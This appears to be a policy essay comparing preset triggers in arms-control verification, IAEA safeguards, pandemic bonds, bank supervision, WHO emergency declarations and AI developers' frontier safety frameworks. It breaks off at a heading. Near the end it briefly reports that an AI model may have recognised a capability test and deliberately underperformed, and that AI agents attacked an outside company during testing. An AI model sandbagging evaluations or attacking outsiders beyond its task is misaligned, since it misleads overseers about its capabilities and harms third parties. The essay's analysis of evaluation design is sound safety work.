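A rule that judges each reading separately becomes more likely to produce a false accusation as tests accumulate. With an accusation level of 185 kilotons, a country that carries out five tests at exactly 150 has about an 80 per cent chance of triggering at least one accusation. It makes more sense to judge the whole series together. If the errors are independent, averaging the logarithms of twenty readings reduces a factor-of-two uncertainty to about 17 per cent, which is easily enough to distinguish a country that regularly tests at 150 kilotons from one that regularly tests at 200.

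Repeated violations are also harder to hide than a single one. Early in 1987 the Defense Department told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have a yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because the chance of a 300-kiloton test being measured at 150 or less was under 1 in 40, and the chance of this happening in three such tests was roughly 1 in 64,000.

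Those odds hold only for random error. A mistake in the geological correction shifts every reading the same way, and averaging does not remove it, so the dispute over the correction mattered more than the dispute over random error. If the Americans had made the correction too large, and the Soviet government had known, it could have tested above the limit year after year with little risk.

### The accusation

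In 1976, with ratification stalled, the two governments each announced that they would observe the limit anyway. They did not exchange the data that the treaty's protocol required, because the exchange was due to begin only on ratification. Each side was to have disclosed the geology of its test sites and the yields of two past explosions in each distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its instruments.

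The US Senate would not approve the treaty, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. But without approval, the information that might have improved the measurements stayed secret. Exchanging this information might not have settled the matter, though, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

Edward Ifft, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that charges of cheating soon appeared, mostly through leaks to conservative newspaper columnists. The White House had been warned about the measurement error but was unprepared for the outcry, and scientists could not refute the charges because the same data could support an estimate on either side of the 150-kiloton limit. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* treated Soviet violations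 as fact. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

The accusers argued mainly that several tests in Kazakhstan had produced much larger P-wave magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, and that the largest explosions there had grown markedly about two years after the signing. The argument from magnitudes depends on the correction. With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit, but so did about the same number of American tests when seismologists applied the same method to them. The growth in yields is harder to interpret, because a similar pattern had occurred in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site.

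The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues calculated the yields of the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. Using P waves alone, they got an average of 153 kilotons. Adding surface waves for the two tests with usable records lowered the average to 150 and the highest single estimate from 176 to 161. These figures use a correction of 0.35, which the group had chosen to make the P-wave results agree with the surface-wave results, so anyone who doubted the correction had reason to doubt the averages.

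Opinion still moved steadily towards a larger correction. Government panels kept recommending one, and officials increased it several times in a decade. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, attributed "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating" to the failure to allow properly for geology. British seismologists had been estimating lower yields than their American counterparts for years, and Ifft writes that people eventually accepted the British figures as more accurate. He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has established whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded 150 kilotons, by accident or on purpose. The statistics make regular testing well above the limit unlikely, but they cannot rule out an occasional test at 170 or 180 kilotons.

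### Letting the other side in

Access to test sites broke the deadlock. Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for a complete ban on tests, and in 1986 Reagan offered to negotiate towards one if the two governments first fixed the verification of the 1974 treaty. Their new delegations turned to a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast it does so shows how large the explosion was. The method's claimed accuracy was a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons.

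Soviet scientists used the method to monitor an explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and American scientists used it to monitor one in Kazakhstan on September 14. The 1990 protocol required advance notice of every test. It allowed the other side to measure any test above 50 kilotons with CORRTEX, inspect the site for any test above 35 kilotons, and record specified tests at three seismic stations inside the testing country. The treaty came into force on December 11, 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed.

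The levels of 35 and 50 kilotons are far below the 150-kiloton limit, so the verifier has a right to look closely at tests that are well within it. I think this is the cleverest part of the protocol's design. The low levels also make it hard to hide a violation by understating the size of a planned test. To keep inspectors away, a government would have to announce less than 35 kilotons and explode more than 150, and distant seismometers with a factor-of-two error would almost certainly detect a discrepancy that large.

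The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could also reach a factor of 1.3 once scientists had calibrated the Soviet test site. It thought a few CORRTEX measurements would be enough for the calibration, after which no foreign inspectors would need to be present. Neither method was used much. Under the protocol, Soviet teams monitored two American tests before American testing stopped in 1992, but the Americans never monitored a Soviet test because Gorbachev had suspended testing in 1991.

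### How much plutonium can go missing?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) lists the current values as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium that is not highly enriched. These figures include an allowance for material lost in processing, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

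The second part of the goal concerns time. An edition of the agency's glossary on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website defines detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. In general, it should match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the pessimistic assumptions behind it, which are that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the processes, perhaps with dummy parts, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb.

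To check whether a significant quantity is missing, inspectors compare what a plant held at the start of a period, usually a year, plus what came in and minus what went out, with what they find at the end. They also visit during the period to catch a sudden removal. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017), the agency has given more weight to the goal for quantity.

The annual balance has the same statistical problem as the test ban. If the errors in a plant's measurements over a year have a combined standard deviation of 10 kilograms of plutonium, inspectors who accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years can raise the alarm only when more than 16.4 kilograms seem to be missing. They will then detect a real loss of 8 kilograms about one time in five. To detect it 95 per cent of the time with the same rate of false alarms, they would need a standard deviation of about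 2.4 kilograms, which is about a quarter of one per cent of the plutonium handled by a plant that processes a tonne a year.

Critics say 8 kilograms is too high. Moore points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The agency's assumptions are also hard to reconcile with each other. Its time goal supposes a state that has rehearsed every step and built every other component, and such a state might well need less plutonium than a beginner.

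Money is the main obstacle to a lower figure. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would require inspections about twice as often from a chronically underfunded agency, so any change becomes a political fight among its members. It would also require better instruments. The imaginary plant with an error of 2.4 kilograms, which just meets the goal for 8 kilograms, would detect a loss of 4 kilograms only half the time. The present value therefore partly reflects what governments will pay for. Moore accepts that this may leave a gap in the system and wants the risk kept under review. That is reasonable, but Moore does not say who would decide that the gap had become too large.

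Nuclear material accounts don't cover material that a state never declared. To check for it, the agency needs wider access, which states grant through an additional protocol to their safeguards agreements. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force that year. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it limited that conclusion to declared material. Having a protocol in force evidently isn't enough to support the broader conclusion, but the agency does state the narrower one when that is all it can support.

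### Writing a threshold that someone can check

Both sides must be able to observe what they agree to measure. The 1974 negotiations nearly failed over this, because the Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions for engineering work such as digging canals and creating underground gas stores. A device for that work is essentially the same as a weapon, and nobody can tell from a seismogram what an explosion was for. The negotiators therefore classified explosions by location. Each country declared its weapons test sites, and any explosion inside them counted as a weapons test. Any explosion elsewhere came under a second treaty with the same limit of 150 kilotons for each individual blast.

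The parties should also agree in advance how much error they will accept. In 1974 American officials considered a factor of two good enough. By 1987 the standard had become a factor of 1.3, and the Office of Technology Assessment reports that many people thought the government had picked that figure because CORRTEX could achieve it. If one side can change the standard later, it can tighten it to discredit a treaty it has come to dislike or loosen it to excuse a violation. A developer has the same freedom if it reports an AI model as just below a capability threshold without stating the error in its test.

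Some readings remain ambiguous despite everyone's best efforts. Even the designers of a bomb cannot predict its yield exactly, so the two governments recorded an understanding that "one or two slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as a violation. Such a breach would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. This was a sensible but incomplete solution, because the governments put no figure on "slight" and did not specify what would follow if consultations settled nothing. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is stricter on this point, because it requires the activity to stop if doubt remains.

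A tolerance also tempts governments to exceed the limit deliberately. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that a government might risk one or two tests slightly above the limit and explain them away as accidents. It advised choosing a threshold at which small overshoots would not matter. If the parties will not make an accusation over readings up to 190 kilotons, they should be able to accept tests of 190 kilotons, and probably a few larger ones whose yields happen to be underestimated.

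## What has happened when preset triggers governed emergency responses?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the size of nuclear tests but did not specify what would happen to a country that exceeded the limit. Insurers, bank supervisors and health agencies have attempted the harder task of setting the response in advance as well. Their triggers have been tested in a pandemic, two waves of bank failures and several Ebola epidemics, with mixed results.

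### The pandemic bonds

When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, donors were slow to send money. To address this, the World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which insured the world's poorest countries against large outbreaks. According to the World Bank (2017), investors bought $320 million of bonds and took on another $105 million of risk through contracts called swaps. The bonds ran for three years and paid interest at 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark rate, depending on the class of bond. Donor countries paid the premiums. If an outbreak met the trigger, the investors lost some or all of their money and the poor countries received it.

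Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, said in 2017 that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). The bonds' 386-page prospectus asked for a good deal more. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus, all of which had to hold at once:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
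- there were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank;
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths;
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20 per cent of the cases;
- cases in the Bank's borrowing countries were growing exponentially, as calculated by AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling company.

The Ebola terms were similar. Artemis (2018), a trade publication that follows such bonds, reported that investors in the riskier class would lose 30 per cent of their money once confirmed deaths passed 250 and the disease had spread to a second country. An outbreak began in eastern Congo in August 2018 and passed 250 deaths by that December. In June 2019 a family carried the virus into Uganda, but only four people died there, and the terms required 20 deaths in a second country. More than 1,600 people had died by the time the World Health Organization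 (WHO) declared an international emergency that July, according to AP's *Ebola outbreak in Congo declared a global health emergency*, but the bonds never paid out for the outbreak.

Congo did receive $50 million for this outbreak from the facility's "cash window", a separate fund that a committee of donors could spend at its discretion. If the insurance had paid out at the June 2019 death toll, investors in the riskier class would have lost 60 per cent of their investment. The insurance would then have added about $90 million, assuming the swaps had the same terms.

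In *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) defend the bonds on this point. They argue that the Bank had designed the insurance for epidemics that spread to several countries, so critics should have attacked that choice instead of the trigger. This defence is fair to the people who wrote the contract, but health workers in Congo were spending money to keep Ebola from crossing the border, and the insurance would pay out only after it had crossed.

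The bonds were designed for events like COVID-19, but they still paid out slowly. They could not pay out before March 24, 2020, 12 weeks after WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on December 31, 2019. On April 9, with well over a million cases worldwide, AIR's first calculation found that the growth condition had not been met. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* suggests this may have been because the calculation included China, where the outbreak was receding. The second calculation, released on April 17, found enough growth from March 31 onwards. Investors lost all $150 million in the riskier class and a sixth of the $275 million in the safer one, a total of $195.84 million. The Bank divided this among 64 countries, which each received $1 million to $15 million, and all of the money had reached them by the end of September.

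The Bank notes that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the trigger was met, or 0.62 per cent of the world's total. Meenan replies in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a severe crisis were visible much earlier. Low counts are also unreliable where few laboratories can test for the disease.

Critics also thought the price was too high. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist quoted by Good Authority, called the bonds "a good deal for investors, not for global health". The expected loss, according to the models used to price the bonds, was 3.57 per cent a year for the safer class and 7.74 per cent for the riskier one. On the bonds alone, donors were paying about $25 million a year to cover an expected loss of about $15 million. Donors eventually paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance paid out $195.84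 million, so the investors lost money. That doesn't answer Jonas's main complaint, which was that the Bank had made payouts less likely in order to attract investors.

Meenan doubts that investors asked for the growth condition, which made the bonds harder to understand. A likelier motive is a lower premium, since every extra condition makes a payout rarer. Each condition also adds another way for the insurance to fail. Meenan writes that the bonds might not have paid for COVID-19 at all if the case counts had followed a slightly different path. The Bank didn't renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020, though Clarke argued for better insurance instead of none in *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*.

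### Closing banks before they run out of capital

Deaths are a lagging indicator, because they rise only after the danger has been growing for some time. Madhav and colleagues imagine an insurance policy that pays out after 20 deaths from Nipah virus. Forty people fall ill and 19 of them die within three weeks. The last patient dies a week later, which triggers the payout after the outbreak is over.

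American bank supervisors have a similar problem with a bank's capital, the amount its owners would have left if the bank sold everything at the values in its accounts and paid its debts. When a bank fails, a government fund repays insured depositors. The fund should lose little or nothing if supervisors close the bank while it still has some capital.

In the 1980s, US bank supervisors often waited to act on troubled banks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet their capital minimums. Its report, *Bank Supervision* (1991), found that in about half of them supervision had fixed neither the capital shortage nor its causes. GAO found that supervisors preferred to work informally with the banks, and that in 37 cases they could and should have done more. It called for a "tripwire system" that would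 force supervisors to act on specific unsafe practices.

Congress adopted only part of this idea. Its 1991 law attached compulsory action to capital and left supervisors much freer in how they dealt with unsafe practices. The rule is called prompt corrective action. In simplified form, leaving out two further capital ratios, it works like this today:

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of all assets | What follows |
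|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | A plan to restore capital, limits on growth, no dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Stronger measures, such as a forced sale or new directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | 2% or less | Closure within 90 days, unless the supervisor and the deposit insurer agree on a better course |

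Risk-weighting counts safe assets, such as government bonds, at less than their full value, so a bank needs less capital to hold them.

More than 300 banks failed in the crisis that began in 2007, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Every bank that went through prompt corrective action and then failed still cost the fund money. As a share of assets, those losses were about as large as the losses at banks that failed without going through it. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, found that supervisors had applied the rule appropriately. It blamed the limits of a framework based on capital and the speed of the downturn.

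But GAO's comparison includes only failed banks. The rule's defenders say it makes closures more orderly and gives banks a reason to raise capital before they reach a threshold. A bank that raised capital and survived would not appear among the failures, so the rule may have worked better than the comparison suggests.

A bank's capital ratio can fall long after its loans go bad. Suppose a housebuilder stops selling houses in January. It pays the interest on its bank loan out of savings until June, and by late September the loan is 90 days overdue. The bank records the expected loss in its accounts for the last quarter, which its supervisor receives the following January. The supervisor therefore sees the capital ratio fall a year after the loan went bad, and the bank could have gone on paying dividends in the meantime. Managers also have some say over when to recognise a loss, and a bank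 close to a threshold has a reason to delay.

In *Fixing prompt corrective action*, Kupiec (2016) proposed watching an earlier sign, the nonperforming asset coverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital and loss reserves with the loans on which borrowers have stopped paying. The ratio would have helped with the housebuilder.

It would not have helped with Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, and the borrowers were paying on time. But interest rates had risen, so the bonds were worth less than the bank had paid. Accounting rules allowed the bank to value at cost any bonds it intended to hold to maturity. By September 2022 the unrecorded loss was about $16 billion, roughly equal to the bank's entire equity. Its official ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets was still about 16 per cent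 at the end of the year, well above the 10 per cent needed for the top category.

On March 8 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. The prompt corrective action rules had not required the bank or its regulators to do anything by then, and their 90-day deadline for closing a bank would have been too long for a two-day run.

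A trigger based on market values would have put Silicon Valley Bank in or near the lowest category more than five months before it failed. But it would also have caused many false alarms, because American banks together had about $620 billion of unrecorded bond losses at the end of 2022 and nearly all of them survived. A bank whose depositors stay can wait for its bonds to mature at full value. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors had good reason to leave, because more than 90 per cent of deposits were above the insured limit. A better trigger would therefore have combined bond losses with the share of uninsured deposits.

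Supervisors could have acted without a trigger. The Federal Reserve found in its own review that the bank had 31 open warnings about its safety and soundness when it failed, about three times the number at similar banks. It concluded that supervisors had seen several of the weaknesses but had not done enough to get them fixed.

### When must a government report an outbreak?

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, treat reporting an event and declaring an emergency as separate steps. Some reporting is automatic, so a government must notify WHO within 24 hours about even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype.

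For other events, the government uses a decision instrument with four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of spread to other countries? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO. It must always apply these questions to a case of Ebola, which is not on the list of diseases it must report automatically.

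WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", normally after taking advice from a committee of experts. The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through international spread and potentially require a coordinated response. The regulations set no numerical thresholds for these criteria. A declaration forces governments to do very little, because it leads to temporary recommendations that they may ignore.

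The first declaration came in April 2009, during an outbreak of a new H1N1 influenza. The committee met by telephone within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The pandemic was milder than many had feared, and critics accused WHO of overreacting.

Guinea's health ministry asked WHO for help on March 13, 2014, and a laboratory in Lyon identified Ebola eight days later, according to *Learning from Ebola Virus*. WHO did not declare an emergency until August 8, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

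*Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that the outbreak had met the legal conditions by March, and links the hesitation partly to the backlash over H1N1. If that is right, one apparent false alarm contributed to a much more serious miss. Honigsbaum (2017), drawing on internal documents and interviews, argues instead in *Between Securitisation and Neglect* that by 2014 WHO had come to see Ebola more as a neglected tropical disease than as a threat to global security, so its system for sorting new outbreaks gave it low priority. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* blames the criteria for giving too little weight to whether a country needs outside help. Internal documents showed that some officials also feared a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies.

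These explanations can all be true, because the regulations were loose enough to allow each of them. Critics can say the conditions were met in March, but the text set no count or deadline, so WHO could always answer that in its judgement they were not. It faced the same complaint over the later outbreak in Congo, where its committee declined three times to advise declaring an emergency before advising it in July 2019.

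The 2024 amendments to the regulations, in force since September 2025, created a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and could overwhelm health systems and cause substantial social and economic disruption. The Director-General still decides when an outbreak has reached that level.

The amended rules were soon tested when a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by the rare Bundibugyo virus on May 15, 2026. Two days later the Director-General declared an international emergency, but not a pandemic emergency. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had done so before convening the committee. Congo had only eight confirmed cases and Uganda two, with another 246 suspected in Congo, according to Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo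 and Uganda* (2026). These counts were far below what a trigger set at 250 confirmed deaths would have required.

Even so, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases in Congo by November 17, including 5,678 deaths. The outbreak was probably well established before anyone detected it, no approved vaccine existed for this virus, and fighting kept health workers out of some areas. The declaration could do little about these problems. The trigger does not seem to have been at fault, but how much an early trigger helps depends on the response that follows.

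The Pandemic Fund (2025), an international fund that helps countries prepare for outbreaks, now uses WHO's emergency declaration as the main trigger for its board to consider emergency money. This trigger is much simpler than the conditions on the pandemic bonds, but Madhav and colleagues warn that it could make WHO more or less willing to declare an emergency. They consider the risk greater if the agency making the declaration also receives the money.

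### A badly chosen indicator or an automatic response?

| | Pandemic bonds | Prompt corrective action | Declaration of an international emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | COVID-19: 11 weeks after WHO's declaration | Silicon Valley Bank: no action before it failed | Ebola: over four months after identification in 2014, two days in 2026 |
| False alarms | None | Probably few, since a bank short of capital is usually in real trouble | H1N1 in 2009, according to critics |
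| Gaming | A government could delay control measures until the outbreak qualifies | A bank can delay recognising losses | A government can avoid reporting cases |
| Political override | Very little once the contract is signed | Limited, mainly over how and when to close a bank | Almost complete |

Some ways of gaming a trigger are more likely than others. Madhav and colleagues call it conceivable that a government would relax disease control until the trigger is met. They find it somewhat more plausible that a government would take half-hearted measures, which harm the economy less and make a payout more likely if they fail. A government might also search harder for cases to qualify, which would be welcome. Hiding an outbreak is more tempting, because other countries may punish the one that reports it, as happened to South Africa after it reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus. In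 banking, a supervised bank prepares the accounts that determine whether its own trigger is met.

Most of the failures came from the choice of indicator. Capital was a poor indicator of Silicon Valley Bank's condition, and the requirement for deaths in a second country ruled out a payout for Congo. The trigger was never met in either case, so a faster or stricter automatic response would have made no difference. The COVID-19 calculation of April 9 is the best example of the automatic response itself failing. No sensible committee would have concluded from a slowdown in China that poor countries did not yet need the money, but the contract let nobody overrule the formula.

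Discretion has a poor record too. Supervisors in the 1980s, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, and WHO in 2014 all had discretion and reason to worry, but did too little. The declaration of May 2026 is the best argument for discretion, because WHO's Director-General used that discretion to skip a step and act on eight confirmed cases.

There was also some justification for the late indicators, because a more drastic automatic response requires stronger evidence, and strong evidence of an epidemic or a failing bank tends to arrive late. Investors who may lose everything want proof that an epidemic is real, and a bank's owners will challenge a closure based on a hunch. OpenAI's monitoring rule can stop a training run after half an hour of doubt partly because a pause is easy to reverse.

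One way around this is to use more than one threshold, with limited, reversible steps when signs are early and uncertain, and drastic steps once there is proof. The pandemic facility came close to this. Its cash window paid out for Congo's outbreak when the insurance did not, but the early money depended on a committee's consent. For banks, an early step could be a compulsory limit on growth when a bank relies heavily on uninsured deposits, long before anyone considers closing it. In 1991 and again in 2011, GAO asked for triggers tied to unsafe practices. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors were still largely free to decide how to follow up on the 31 warnings they had issued.

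## How do AI developers set thresholds, and have they kept to them?

An AI developer with safety thresholds writes them itself, tests its own models against them and decides what to do about the results. It sets this out in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

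### From threat model to safeguard

A framework begins with a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, a criminal gang without skilled hackers might use a model to break into large companies. The developer then sets a capability threshold at the point where the threat becomes realistic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds with those of its rivals. OpenAI classes a model as "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It classes a model as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

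After setting a threshold, developers need evaluations, which are tests that should show whether a model has reached it. They can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use substitutes such as a simulated company network. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from dangerous, but passing one is only weak evidence of danger, because answering questions about viruses is much easier than turning a virus into a weapon. Karnofsky suggests pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. For example, the model might have to coach an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If it succeeded, no harder test would be left, and the developer should assume that the model may well have the dangerous ability.

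The result determines which safeguards the developer needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes OpenAI's rules. The company does not release a model rated High until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, and the work has to wait until they are ready. Meta explicitly promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical level if it cannot reduce the risk.

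Developers have sometimes acted without proof that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology while saying it had no definitive evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. Doubt was enough to trigger a response, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule. These cases are the best evidence that capability thresholds influence what companies do, although the companies responded by adding safeguards, which costs them much less than withholding a model.

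### Where the thresholds came from

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", with each company deciding for itself what was intolerable.

When Karnofsky proposed his tripwire capabilities that December, he observed that the companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they had arrived at them. He did not blame them, since waiting for thorough research could have taken years. His own list has six abilities:

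- advising a non-expert on how to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a state programme with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- making professional persuasion dramatically more effective for the money spent;
- greatly improving the cyber operations of a state programme with moderate resources;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws;
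- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself.

To qualify, an ability had to be likely to appear fairly soon and create a plausible risk that would be hard to reduce. It also needed a non-trivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. These criteria exclude fraud, for example, because banks would probably respond to the first AI-assisted frauds by improving their defences before the losses became catastrophic. Both damage thresholds are well above the one in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which counts more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident as catastrophic.

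By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three, according to METR's lists. Naver, a South Korean internet company, had a condition for halting deployment but no capability thresholds, while xAI described thresholds that it "may utilize".

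METR's count of halting conditions is out of date for Anthropic, which in February 2026 replaced the policy METR had examined. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) collected every public version of the frameworks and still found twelve developers that had one, but did not repeat METR's count.

### Working out the expected harm

Comparing the frameworks is difficult because they measure different things. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would cause, whereas OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues try to convert both into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year (N) by the probability of success (P) and the harm from each success (h). They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, then scale the difference by a factor s for how widely the developer releases the model:

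extra harm = s × (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀),

where 1 means with AI and 0 means without it.

Their figures for ransomware and similar attacks on large companies show how this works. Without AI, attackers make 50,000 attempts a year. Half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. Selling the public a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60 per cent succeed. That makes 3,000 more successful attacks and $12 billion of extra harm.

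| How the developer releases the model | Exposure compared with public access | Extra harm a year from this type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | 2 | $24 billion |
| Public online access | 1 | $12 billion |
| Public online access with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion |
| Approved customers only | 0.009 | $108 million |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | About 0 |

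In the model, the ten types of attack together cause $67.9 billion of extra harm a year if access is public. To bring this below $1 billion, a benchmark borrowed from SB 53, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the public level. This replaces a vague promise of "trusted access" with a limit an auditor could test.

The numbers themselves are much weaker. Anterola and colleagues call them illustrative priors, meaning their own starting guesses. They chose the attack figures so that the ten types would add up to $500 billion, an external estimate of the annual cost of cybercrime. The actual cost could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They have no source for the exposure factors, and they leave out any help AI gives defenders.

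The $12 billion depends on some large assumptions too. It counts only the added attempts and assumes that the people behind the original 50,000 would not succeed more often by using the same model. If they also succeeded 60 per cent of the time, the extra harm would be $32 billion. The 60 per cent comes from a simulated network where the attacker was already inside and nobody was defending it. When Anterola and colleagues multiply their estimates for each stage of an attack, they get a success rate of 8.4 per cent, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They acknowledge the discrepancy but do not resolve it.

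The zero for internal use is also doubtful, because it accounts for theft and rogue employees but not for a model that attacks an outsider during testing, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

The proposed threshold is crossed the first time a model completes a 32-step attack on the simulated network within a fixed computing budget. Anterola and colleagues say this threshold would stand even if their estimates of harm changed. They reason that no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and that people will argue less about whether a model has finished it than about a particular percentage. The dollar estimates do not determine the threshold. Even a model that never completed the attack would add an estimated $49.9 billion a year in harm if the public had access to it, mostly by helping with phishing and other common crimes, and that is already about 50 times the benchmark.

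To keep one noisy result from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough to meet that condition. This causes few false alarms, because a model that cannot complete the attack will not produce even one success. Misses are the bigger problem. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and a tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

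### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues do not propose a numerical threshold for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can estimate how often people attempt them or how often they succeed, or check a guess against real outcomes. AI already helps a great deal with planning, but obtaining, preparing and spreading a dangerous agent still takes materials and practical skill. Laboratory automation may be lowering those barriers. No single existing test covers the whole process, can be repeated by outsiders, and still leaves current models room to improve.

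The closest thing to a full test is Anthropic's own trials, which measure how much a model improves the protocols people write. The improvement was 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the true figure for Opus 4.5 may have been 2 or higher. Opus 4.6's lower result could also be noise, or the model may have recognised the test and underperformed.

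The third proposed threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It would apply if a company's models improved at least five times as fast as their earlier trend for at least three months. On an index that combines many tests, Mythos Preview scored 161, against 145 for an Anthropic model released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the past trend of about 16, which is below the threshold.

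Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace over a year, if automation is plausibly responsible. Mythos Preview was about 10 points ahead of the old trend after those 134 days, which is about 60 per cent of the roughly 16-point lead that a doubled pace would produce in a full year. The scores do not show how much of the gain came from automation.

### The same ability, two different responses

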